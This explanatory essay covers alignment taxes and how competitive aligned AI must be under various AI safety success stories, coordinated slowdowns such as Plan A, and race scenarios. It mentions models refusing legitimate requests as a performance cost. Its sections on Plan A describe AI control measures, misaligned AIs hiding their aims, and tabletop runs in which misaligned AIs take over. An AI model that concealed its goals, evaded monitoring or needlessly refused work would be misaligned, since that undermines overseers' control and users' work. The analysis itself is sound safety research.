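# How competitive aligned AI must be under different AI safety success stories

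## Success stories for AI, and what keeping up with unaligned rivals means

In AI safety, competitiveness is how well a safe AI system can keep up with systems whose developers took less care. Developers usually have to give something up for safety. They may spend months testing a model, pay people to check its work, or accept worse performance on some tasks, and a rival that skips all this can have a stronger product in use sooner. Whether this handicap is fatal depends on how one expects AI development to go well. If governments have agreed to hold back the most advanced AI, a safe system can be slow and expensive and still succeed. If many companies and states go on competing for decades without such an agreement, even a modest handicap may cause safe systems to be replaced by less safe ones.

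### What alignment is, and why it has a price

The technical side of this work is usually called alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

That definition covers quite different projects, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Some researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system reliably does what its users and developers want. Others mean that a system in use should not contribute to bad social trends such as misinformation or inequality. A third group means that future AI far more capable than people should not steer the world towards ends people would reject while hiding its aims until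 nobody can stop it. In the first sense, a system is misaligned wherever its output falls short of the most competent output, so the aligned system can hardly be the weaker one. The worry that safe AI will lose to unsafe AI belongs mainly to the debate about takeover, and "alignment" has the third sense in the argument over competitiveness.

An unaligned rival is a competing AI system whose developer has not done the work needed to align it. It may be much the same model as the aligned one, released without the months of checking, or a design that is more powerful because nobody insisted on understanding its parts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how competition between states could produce such systems. Some people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does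 most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate the world. A race to build it first could lead countries to lower their safety standards to keep up with each other, and in the worst case humans would lose control of the AGI whichever country built it.

The alignment tax, which some authors call the safety tax, is what developers give up in performance, money or time by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to build the unaligned version. At the other, people can build powerful unaligned AI but have no way of building an aligned AI that does anything comparable. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees two ways of coping with the cases in between. Either the people building AI are willing to accept the tax, or research reduces it to a level they will accept.

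A high alignment tax is different from an unsolved alignment problem. Vivek Hebbar, in a short note for a debate on the subject, separates the two by how much more computing power an aligned AGI would need than an unaligned one. If it would need between a hundred and 10²⁵ times as much, or if nobody knows how to build it with any remotely feasible amount, Hebbar considers alignment unsolved and incentives to adopt it a side issue. Hebbar speaks of a tax when the overhead is between 1% and a hundredfold and the world stays competitive for a while. An overhead below 0.001% is no concern. A tax of any size also stops mattering if the leading group is further ahead than the tax sets it back and uses its AI to end the dangerous period. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also separates solving alignment from staying competitive. It says people solve the problem if they build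 superintelligent agents and can safely draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities, and so get the benefits without a catastrophe. This definition doesn't require them to match every unsafe competitor, so they could solve alignment and still lose to one.

In everyday machine learning the term has a narrower use. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a difference between two scores:

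Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, θ_pre is the model after its initial training on large amounts of text, and θ_safe is the same model after safety training. A model that scored 80 before safety training and 77 after it has a tax of three points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity of putting a technique into practice as well as the lost capability, because developers are more likely to adopt a method when both are low. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which deals with AI that follows the law, also includes financial and procedural burdens. It uses the term "alignment subsidy" for the opposite case, in which safety work improves the system.

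A subsidy on benchmarks is good news, but it does not show that aligned AI can compete. The formula compares a model with an earlier version of itself, while a rival may use a different design that nobody knows how to align. The outcome of a contest depends on the gap between how hard it is to build the easiest safe AI of a given power and the easiest dangerous AI of the same power. Safety research might make everyone's models more useful without narrowing that gap.

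### Dai's five success stories

AI safety researchers often say their goal is "safe and efficient" AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested asking them for their "success stories", the scenarios in which their line of work helps lead to a good outcome. Dai credited this use of the phrase to the researcher Rohin Shah and described five stories that had come up over the years.

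In the Sovereign Singleton story, an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. The Pivotal Tool is a more limited AI that people use for one decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions. Dai mentions shutting down all rival AGI projects as an example of such an act.

The Corrigible Contender is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, and has no long-term aims of its own. It acts on the short-term preferences of a person or group. It competes with other people's comparable AIs, and possibly with unaligned ones, for resources and ultimately for influence over the future.

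In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the major powers have agreed to limit the development or deployment of AI to give safety researchers more time to work out how to build a very safe and highly capable AGI. Meanwhile, people use relatively safe, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve technical problems, and it matters little that these AIs are behind the state of the art. In the Research Assistant story, a project that is already slightly ahead widens its lead by building AIs that do safety or capability research, or that earn money for more computing power and staff.

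Dai compared the five along seven dimensions, of which three concern competitiveness directly. The entries are Dai's own judgements.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability needed over rival systems | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Accepts a trade-off of capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
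| Depends on strong worldwide coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool both need a large advantage in capability, yet they can tolerate safety measures that reduce capability, because the advantage comes early and then ends the contest. A project that is far enough ahead can give up some capability for safety, and once its AI has kept competitors from arising, there is nobody left to fall behind. A contender always has rivals who benefit from whatever it gives up, which is why it has the only unqualified "No" in the row on trade-offs.

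In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, coordination replaces the large lead that other stories rely on. Shah, whom Dai also credited with this story, did not take strong coordination as given. He thought rather weak coordination might be enough if the safe, limited AIs gave up little competitiveness, but that it would have to be strong if powerful unaligned AI turned out to be very easy to build. Competitiveness lost to safety therefore still matters in a world that has agreed to go slowly, because it affects how hard the agreement is to keep.

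### From five stories to four

For competitiveness, the five success stories reduce to four. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver corresponds to the coordinated slowdown, in which governments or developers jointly hold back the most capable AI while safety work continues. The Research Assistant corresponds to the race story, in which a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, often with AI doing the research. The Corrigible Contender corresponds to the contender story, in which an aligned AI serves its users while competing indefinitely with other systems.

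The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool can be grouped as one story, in which a single system is decisive, because Dai's entries for them are the same in all three rows. They would still be very different to build. Dai rates the sovereign's safety problems as very hard and the tool's as medium, but the tool depends far more on the good judgment of the humans who give it orders.

A slowdown and a race are intermediate stages, while the contender and the decisive system are possible end states. Dai describes research assistants as paving the way to one of the other, more definitive success stories, and a slowdown is likewise meant to gain time for building something better. An approach to alignment that works well during a slowdown may therefore still leave open what happens when the slowdown ends. Dai also mentions hybrids, in which a sovereign has to compete with others or a corrigible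 AI faces no competition. These suggest that how large an alignment tax is tolerable depends more on whether rivals persist than on how obedient the AI is.

### Three schemes for measuring competitiveness

An aligned AI system may keep up with its rivals in one respect and fall behind in another. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it can do the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can build it as early as rival systems, or not much later. All three are matters of degree.

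Date is the easiest of these to overlook. One old proposal for safe AI is to scan the brains of trustworthy people and run the scans as software ("uploads"). According to a classic criticism, which Kokotajlo cites as an example of a failure on date, AI modelled loosely on the brain will probably arrive before anyone can upload a person. Uploads would then come too late, even if they were safe and highly capable.

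Christiano doubts that performance and cost need separate names, because money usually buys performance. Even for nuclear weapons, one can ask how much more an equally destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost. In his view, a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", can therefore cover both. Kokotajlo replied that the price of performance varies greatly with the situation. In an economy that AI takes over gradually, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. For AI advisers to powers in a strategic struggle, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. That seems a good reason to keep the terms separate when comparing success stories, since the exchange rate between performance and cost varies from one story to the next.

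Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges each proposal on two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness means that a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would serve the purposes for which people want advanced AI, such as the economic niches they want AGI to fill. To explain why such tests are needed, Hubinger considers the proposal to "do nothing", which is safe in itself but doesn't help, because everyone else carries on as before. A useful proposal has to reduce the overall danger, for example by showing others how to build safe AI, assisting with later alignment research, or giving its owners a decisive advantage that they can use to make the world safer.

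Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* starts with the burden that alignment places on the developer. Leike worked at OpenAI at the time, and the examples come from the company's early language models.

A performance tax is any loss of performance compared with the unaligned model. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing in the original training data removed most of the loss. Usability improved, and human raters on average clearly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike adds that this comparison does not count content restrictions, which can create a separate performance tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

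A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the size of the model. If someone found an alignment method that kept working however capable AI became, humanity would have to pay to find it only once.

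The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model (one that has finished its initial training) into a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike warns against extrapolating that improvement, because at some point the existing techniques will stop working on more capable models and their replacements will need new infrastructure.

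The three schemes overlap without quite matching:

| Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike | Where they do not line up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Performance competitiveness | Performance tax | Kokotajlo compares the system with its rivals, Hubinger with the uses people have for it, Leike with the same model before alignment |
| Cost | Training competitiveness, for the cost of building | Development tax, for the cost of building | Kokotajlo includes running costs; Leike can count them as a performance tax; Hubinger's two tests give them no clear place |
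| Date | Training competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax | Hubinger measures delay against the leader's lead; Leike's clock starts only when a pretrained model exists |

The mismatch over running costs is the most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a safety method adds nothing to the cost of training but doubles the cost of every answer. It passes Hubinger's test of training competitiveness but fails on cost by Kokotajlo's definition. Kokotajlo expected running costs to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating a system. That may hold if one system determines the outcome early, but if AI systems work side by side for years, the running costs keep accumulating.

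Leike's time-to-deployment tax also leaves out any research needed before training can begin. If a safe design needs five years of such research, the tax does not include those years, though they count heavily against the design's date-competitiveness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) compares the total time taken by two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One is a responsible project that hurries where it can while keeping its chance of success above 25%, and the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky claims that the responsible project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By this estimate, if the reckless project takes two years, the responsible one will normally take at least three. If the reckless project takes four years or more, the responsible one will normally take at least two years longer.

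The reasons are mostly those of ordinary engineering. A careful team has to build extra parts for monitoring, test for longer, and investigate when something odd happens instead of patching it and moving on. Having people review important events also limits how fast the team can move. Yudkowsky compares this work to building space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, and to writing NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These analogies don't establish the figure of 50%, but they make it hard to believe that there will be no delay.

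### Turning lost performance into computing costs

A three-point loss on a benchmark is hard to compare with a financial cost or a delay, so Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to recover it. When the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one on a task, it is given more computing power at inference, the stage when a finished model answers questions or does work. If it needs T% more to match the unaligned model's performance, the alignment tax on that task is T%.

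A simple way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and a scoring method picks the best. If the aligned model must always run best-of-2 to catch up, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. That is right if the model produces the four answers after a first attempt has fallen short. If the hard tasks are identified beforehand and the model produces four answers to each instead of one, the extra work is three answers on a tenth of the tasks, or 30%.

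On this scale, a tax of 100% means that the aligned system needs twice as much compute. Other writers use "100%" for the case in which nobody can build a useful aligned system, so the two usages are easy to confuse. The conversion works only where more compute restores the lost performance. A model that refuses a certain kind of request will still refuse it when sampled four times, and a model that lacks some ability may give a bad answer in each of a hundred attempts. In such cases there is no finite T, and one has to say that the aligned system cannot do the task.

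### Margins, and an example system

The margin of a success story is how much weaker, more expensive or later an aligned system can be than its unaligned rivals before the story fails. An agenda is a research programme for making AI aligned. One agenda, debate, has AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Another is to build predictors that answer questions without pursuing goals. An agenda suits a story if its tax is no larger than the story's margin.

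Aligned AI has to be compared with its unaligned rivals separately on performance, cost and date, because a success story can tolerate a large gap on one and only a small gap on another. Leike estimates that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch models. For AI that does alignment research and has no customers to lose, he estimates that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, though a delay would still hurt.

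Suppose a developer has built an aligned AI agent, the example system, and an unaligned rival of the same general kind exists. The example system needs twice the rival's inference compute to match its performance, and it becomes available three months after the rival. It also needs human approval for every consequential action, such as moving money, changing software that other people rely on, or starting a laboratory experiment.

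The doubled compute is a 100% tax by Leike's conversion. The developer can spend twice as much as the rival, which makes the system performance-competitive in Kokotajlo's terms but expensive, or match the rival's budget and have the system complete half as many tasks or do them less well. The three-month delay is a shortfall in date-competitiveness, but it passes Hubinger's test of training competitiveness if the developer started with a lead comfortably longer than three months. The delay is optimistic for the aligned developer by Yudkowsky's reckoning, because it would satisfy his 50% rule only if the reckless project took six months or less from start to finish.

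The effect of requiring human approval is harder to estimate. Approval adds no delay when the system explains a theorem or drafts a report that somebody was going to read anyway. When the system acts, it can go only as fast as its reviewers. A reviewer who takes five minutes over each decision can get through 96 in an eight-hour day, however much computing power the system has. Hiring more reviewers raises the total and adds salaries, but each action still waits until a person reads the request and decides, whereas an unaligned rival acts at once.

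## When a coordinated slowdown holds rivals back

An unaligned rival that acts immediately is a threat only if someone can build and run it. In a coordinated slowdown, an aligned system therefore has to keep up only with the systems others can still build, whether they follow the agreement or break it. Those systems may be far weaker than what the technology would allow.

The strongest case for this story is that much of what people want AI for, such as the medical work in Wei Dai's version, doesn't require the most capable AI possible. A hospital that uses a slow, heavily checked diagnostic system loses nothing to its competitors if they have to use one too. An alignment tax that would ruin a company in an open market becomes an ordinary expense when the whole industry bears it. The case for delay is even stronger, because if nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system, several more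 years of research might help, while spending more on computing power won't.

Rohin Shah's point about coordination limits this argument. The further the permitted AI falls behind what is possible, the more a government or company can gain by breaking the agreement, and the more inspection and punishment it takes to stop them. How far aligned AI can lag in this story therefore depends on enforcement. Two recent proposals differ greatly in how much capability they would give up.

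### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It recommends a course of action, called Plan A, but doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power demands of large data centres, and the planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of the chips. The governments then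 move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing.

With that in place, the governments forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation quickly builds a more capable one. Companies keep training models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when it reaches about the level of the best human experts. The companies also have to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview for Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

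Plan A is slow only compared with the race it replaces. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AIs in Plan A do most of the safety research themselves, unlike the limited AIs in Dai's story.

That creates a bootstrapping problem, because at first nobody can be sure that the AIs doing the research are aligned. Plan A therefore begins with control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries. The AIs stay in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Under these controls, the AIs help to produce successors honest enough for researchers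 to trust with more of the work. Vast numbers of those successors then look for a kind of AI that people can properly understand, ideally one that can be proved aligned. In the scenario, they succeed by about 2040, but the pause can continue if they fail.

Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could do it in a few years.

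### How large a tax Plan A can absorb

The permitted AI has to be capable enough to do this research. The AI Futures Project has run about ten tabletop exercises that start from a deal like Plan A, with people playing the governments, companies and AIs. In one, the players dropped the research transparency and kept cutting the computing power available for AI development. After several years they had made little progress on alignment, because few people could work with the AIs and the AIs couldn't do alignment research themselves. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened about twice. A game is weak evidence about how real governments would act, but it shows how a slowdown could end having achieved very little.

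Plan A can work even with a very large tax, as long as the AI is capable enough for research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours to imagine an alignment method that works well but needs ten times as much compute, both to train the AI and to run it. For example, developers might go back to models that reason in readable text after the industry had moved to a more efficient internal code that nobody could read. This is a tax of 900% by Leike's conversion. Kokotajlo says this is no problem because data centres keep growing under Plan A and would supply ten times the compute within a year or two.

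How competitive aligned AI must be during a slowdown depends on what the slowdown restricts, which is disputed. The researcher Tom Davidson prefers to ban new data centres and let algorithms improve, so that a broken deal would not leave behind an enormous stock of chips. Kokotajlo considers that reasonable, but points out that a tenfold alignment tax would then slow the work tenfold. He also thinks governments could get rid of data centres more easily than algorithms, which nobody can uninvent. Davidson's version leaves room for a smaller alignment tax while the deal lasts, but would probably end less dangerously if the deal failed.

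### A halt that needs little from AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping instead of slowing down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be catastrophic. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agreement would ban new training runs of that size.

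People could keep using existing AI and build narrow systems, such as those that drive cars. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five more years of such progress, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of that period.

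The halt would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only when, among other things, alignment researchers have a record of success going back years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They don't want to rely on AI to solve alignment, because early human-level AIs may be unable to, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and either kind might be misaligned and hard to control. Since people would do most of the research, the permitted AI would only have to be useful enough to make a long halt tolerable.

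| | Plan A | Agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What governments restrict | The pace of AI research, with a ceiling on capability that rises in steps | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence |
| AI that people may still use | Models up to the level of the best human experts | Existing models, small new ones and narrow applications |
| Who does the alignment research | Mostly AI, under supervision | Mostly people |
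| What the permitted AI has to be able to do | Carry out alignment research and stay ahead of covert projects | Make a long halt tolerable |
| Expected length | About a decade | Possibly several decades |

The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can safely get alignment research out of human-level AI. If they can, a halt gives up the best available tool, but if they can't, Plan A brings the world close to the danger without any benefit. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that people would lose control of millions of brilliant AI agents regardless of regulations. In response to a similar doubt, the AI Futures Project said that if people couldn't control AIs as capable as top experts, the pause would have to come at whatever lower capability level was safe. That is sensible, but weaker AIs would also be worse at the research, so the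 pause would probably have to last longer.

### Covert projects

Some rivals would remain under either agreement. If inspectors find 98.5% of the world's chips, a government may have hidden the other 1.5%. Replying in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the Plan A team estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team gives such a project roughly a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

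The thirtyfold gap gives a rough idea of how large a tax the permitted AI could bear. If compute were all that mattered and a legal project had as much as a leading laboratory had before the deal, a tenfold tax would still leave it with three times as much useful compute as the covert project, while a thirtyfold tax would leave the two level. This margin should grow under Plan A, because legal data centres keep expanding. Under a complete halt, legal projects make no progress, so any progress by the covert project reduces the gap.

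Kokotajlo gives this as one reason he prefers Plan A to a shutdown. Governments can adjust the speed of the legal projects to keep them ahead, but they can't let them go too fast, because a covert project would learn from whatever those projects published. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project wants progress to come mostly from larger data centres, which a covert project cannot copy the way it can copy an algorithm.

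A critic in the same discussion would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The critic estimates that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years and that most hidden chips would wear out in about five. A covert project would also find it harder to turn a clever AI into power in a world without millions of robots for the AI to take over. The Plan A side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The argument that a halt is more exposed to covert projects is therefore weaker if the halt also removes the hardware.

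Kokotajlo also answers the objection that covert projects make any deal pointless, arguing that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the largest companies could presumably do it in a few months without a deal. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal any safer. Astral Codex Ten warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible. Even a small alignment tax might then be too much, since the rivals could be anywhere.

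### Why a government might leave

A government can also compete by breaking the agreement openly. Plan A tries to deter this by letting each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. For example, the US might build its data centres in Mongolia while China builds its own in Canada, or each side might hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Pressing the switch would badly damage both economies, because the victim would retaliate. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be that severe so that governments use the switch only to prevent something worse.

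In an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez raised Davidson's objection that a government's threat to sacrifice its own compute to punish a rival becomes less believable as its economy depends more on AI. Kokotajlo accepted that if the danger looked moderate, the United States might go ahead in the belief that the others would not carry out their threat, leaving everyone else to hope for the best.

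The danger will often be hard to judge. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but experts will argue about whether a new training method is dangerous. In the scenario, the two presidents settle one such dispute by bargaining and threatening each other by phone. The critique objects that governments would be unlikely to put their economies at each other's mercy without agreed rules for settling disputes. The Plan A side replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured deal is better than none.

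Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two governments would find terms acceptable to both. Plan A would attract China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspections can reveal whether a government is keeping its promises, but they don't give it a reason to keep them as the balance of power changes. No monitoring technology can remove the temptation to break them, which would exist even if aligned AI had no competitive disadvantage.

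People would have to give up some of AI's benefits, which is another reason to leave a slowdown, and here the tax does matter. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that better AI might help prevent. Plan A reduces this pressure by permitting AI that makes people much richer, which puts Shah's point into practice. But people would lose some privacy, because most AI use would run on hardware that governments can monitor and, as *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* stresses, nearly everything important in the economy would pass through AI.

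### If the deal collapses

Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 28% over the first five years. Astral Codex Ten mentions mixed precedents. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

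If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than with no deal at all. Kokotajlo expects that by then there might be ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began. Unless someone destroyed the new data centres, the race would restart at a much higher speed, and a developer who stopped for three months to make a system safe would fall further behind than before. Scher and colleagues' proposal has a milder form of the same problem. It leaves existing chips in place, and they acknowledge the concern that a country which broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly.

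Plan A's answer is to use the time well. A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion summarised the reasoning as follows: the treaty will probably fall apart eventually, so slowing down is worthwhile only insofar as alignment research outpaces general AI research. By this standard, a deal that failed after three years in which alignment research pulled well ahead could be worth much more than ten years in which the two advanced together.

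The standard is reasonable, but governments would find it hard to apply. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its aims, so researchers could believe they were ahead when they weren't. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Competitiveness is also a problem. A method that makes AI safe but takes ten times the compute is a success while everybody has to use it, but once the race restarts, any developer can get ten times as much from the same chips by abandoning it. Research during the slowdown therefore has to find alignment methods that work and take little extra compute. Plan A's openness would help, since every developer would already have the method, but they would still have to be willing to spend the extra compute on it.

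The reply still seems right when the alternative is an immediate race, because some progress on alignment is better than none, and the exercises that began with Plan A went much better on average than those that didn't. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Its authors also think it is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3 to 15%, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. An alignment method that is practical only during a slowdown therefore depends on an outcome that is improbable by these estimates.

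### The example system in a slowdown

The example system needs twice its rival's compute, arrives three months later and waits for human approval before every consequential action. Under Plan A, needing twice the compute is a minor disadvantage. If the compute supply grows tenfold in one to two years, it doubles in about four to seven months, which is enough to make up the difference. If governments freeze the supply of chips, the system does half as much work for as long as the freeze lasts, but no rival operating legally can take advantage of that.

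A three-month delay hardly matters in a pause that lasts for years, but it could matter at the start. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues could take effect after the unaligned rival had finished training but before the safer example system had. The rival might then count as existing AI and stay in use, while the example system's developer could no longer complete a large training run. Negotiators would have to provide for such cases.

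Human approval is practical for an AI that recommends treatments or runs a few laboratory experiments, but not for the enormous AI workforce that Plan A needs for alignment research. If a million copies each requested ten approvals a day, and each reviewer could handle 96 a day, the developer would need more than 100,000 reviewers. Plan A avoids this by having other AIs do the routine checking and refer only suspicious actions to people. The example system would need the same change before it could do much of the research, and its developer would then depend on the AI reviewers being trustworthy.

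## When a leading developer is in a race

A developer that is far enough ahead can take time to make its AI safe, even without an agreement to hold rivals back. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest competitor and needs six months to make its next system safe. It can stop, do the work and still release first, with three months to spare. If it were only two months ahead, it would lose its lead before finishing the work. The race story therefore works only if safety work delays the leader by no more than roughly the length of its lead. The best argument for the story is that it depends so little on everyone else, since no government has to sign anything and one responsible company may be enough.

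The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The race story therefore needs a company with a large enough lead to stay ahead despite that loss, and managers who will accept it.

### Growing the lead with AI research

In Wei Dai's Research Assistant story, the leading developer can also extend its lead by building AI that speeds up its research. The AI might answer questions or imitate a human researcher. Dai considers the safety problems of such an assistant fairly easy and assumes that only a few people have access to it.

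Dai doesn't explain why this story allows only "some" loss of capability for the sake of safety, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it starts using an assistant that makes its research one and a half times as fast, where a less careful design would have doubled the speed. The rival has no assistant for the next six months, so the lead grows from six months of ordinary work to nine. Then the rival builds the less careful design, gains half a month of work every month, and catches up 18 months later. The leader has been ahead for two years, compared with one year if its assistant had added nothing. A weaker assistant therefore leaves less time for safety work, but the leader doesn't lose its lead immediately.

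The company also has to decide when to use its lead. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead. The company would keep going until its AI can take over both AI development and safety research, then pause. Each month of pause is more useful at that point because AI does the research much faster. If it worked ten times as fast as people, a three-month pause would produce the same amount of research as people would in 30 months. The company would use most of its lead on this pause but keep some, because the AIs that take over also need time to proceed safely.

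Waiting that long means building more dangerous AI before the main safety work is done. Under the plan, the company accepts some risk of losing control along the way and stops earlier if it can't control more capable systems. According to the distillation, misaligned takeover is still arguably the most likely outcome, because a few months are not enough to achieve a high degree of safety.

A leading developer can slow down early and keep almost all of its lead if its foreign rival advances mainly by stealing its models and algorithms, because the rival will then slow down too.

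### Greenblatt's plans

How much time a developer has depends on who is willing to help. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes five cases, ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from the time available, and the other columns are Greenblatt's.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | What it can afford |
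|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About ten years | Long research programmes, and designs that cost many times as much to run |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A delay of several months, and some new research before training |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | A short delay, and methods that are nearly ready when the lead begins |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited compute and hardly any delay | Methods that fit into the company's normal schedule |
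| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Only what costs the developer nothing |

Plan A is a slowdown like the one *AI 2040* describes. Plan C is the basic race story, and Plan B is a version of it in which a government lengthens the lead.

Plan C leaves little time for alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that if a reckless project would take 18 months, a responsible one would normally take at least 27. The extra nine months would use up the longest lead Greenblatt allows for Plan C, leaving none for the AIs that take over afterwards. Under Plan B, the developer could absorb the same delay, though it would use most of a one-year lead.

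Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the large difference suggests that political will is very valuable. Greenblatt still recommends that most work go towards Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. For alignment research, that means preferring methods that a company could adopt within months, or that a small team could use without asking the company to wait.

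### Why alignment research can bear a large tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike argues that an AI that does a company's safety research can have a much larger performance tax than a commercial product, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. Leike also thinks developers should share their progress on alignment freely rather than compete over it, because everyone benefits when other people's AI is better aligned.

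In Leike's example, the alignment work for a new model would, without a tax, need computing power worth 1% of the model's development cost. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, for a total of 11%. A company would notice the expense but could probably pay it and stay in the race.

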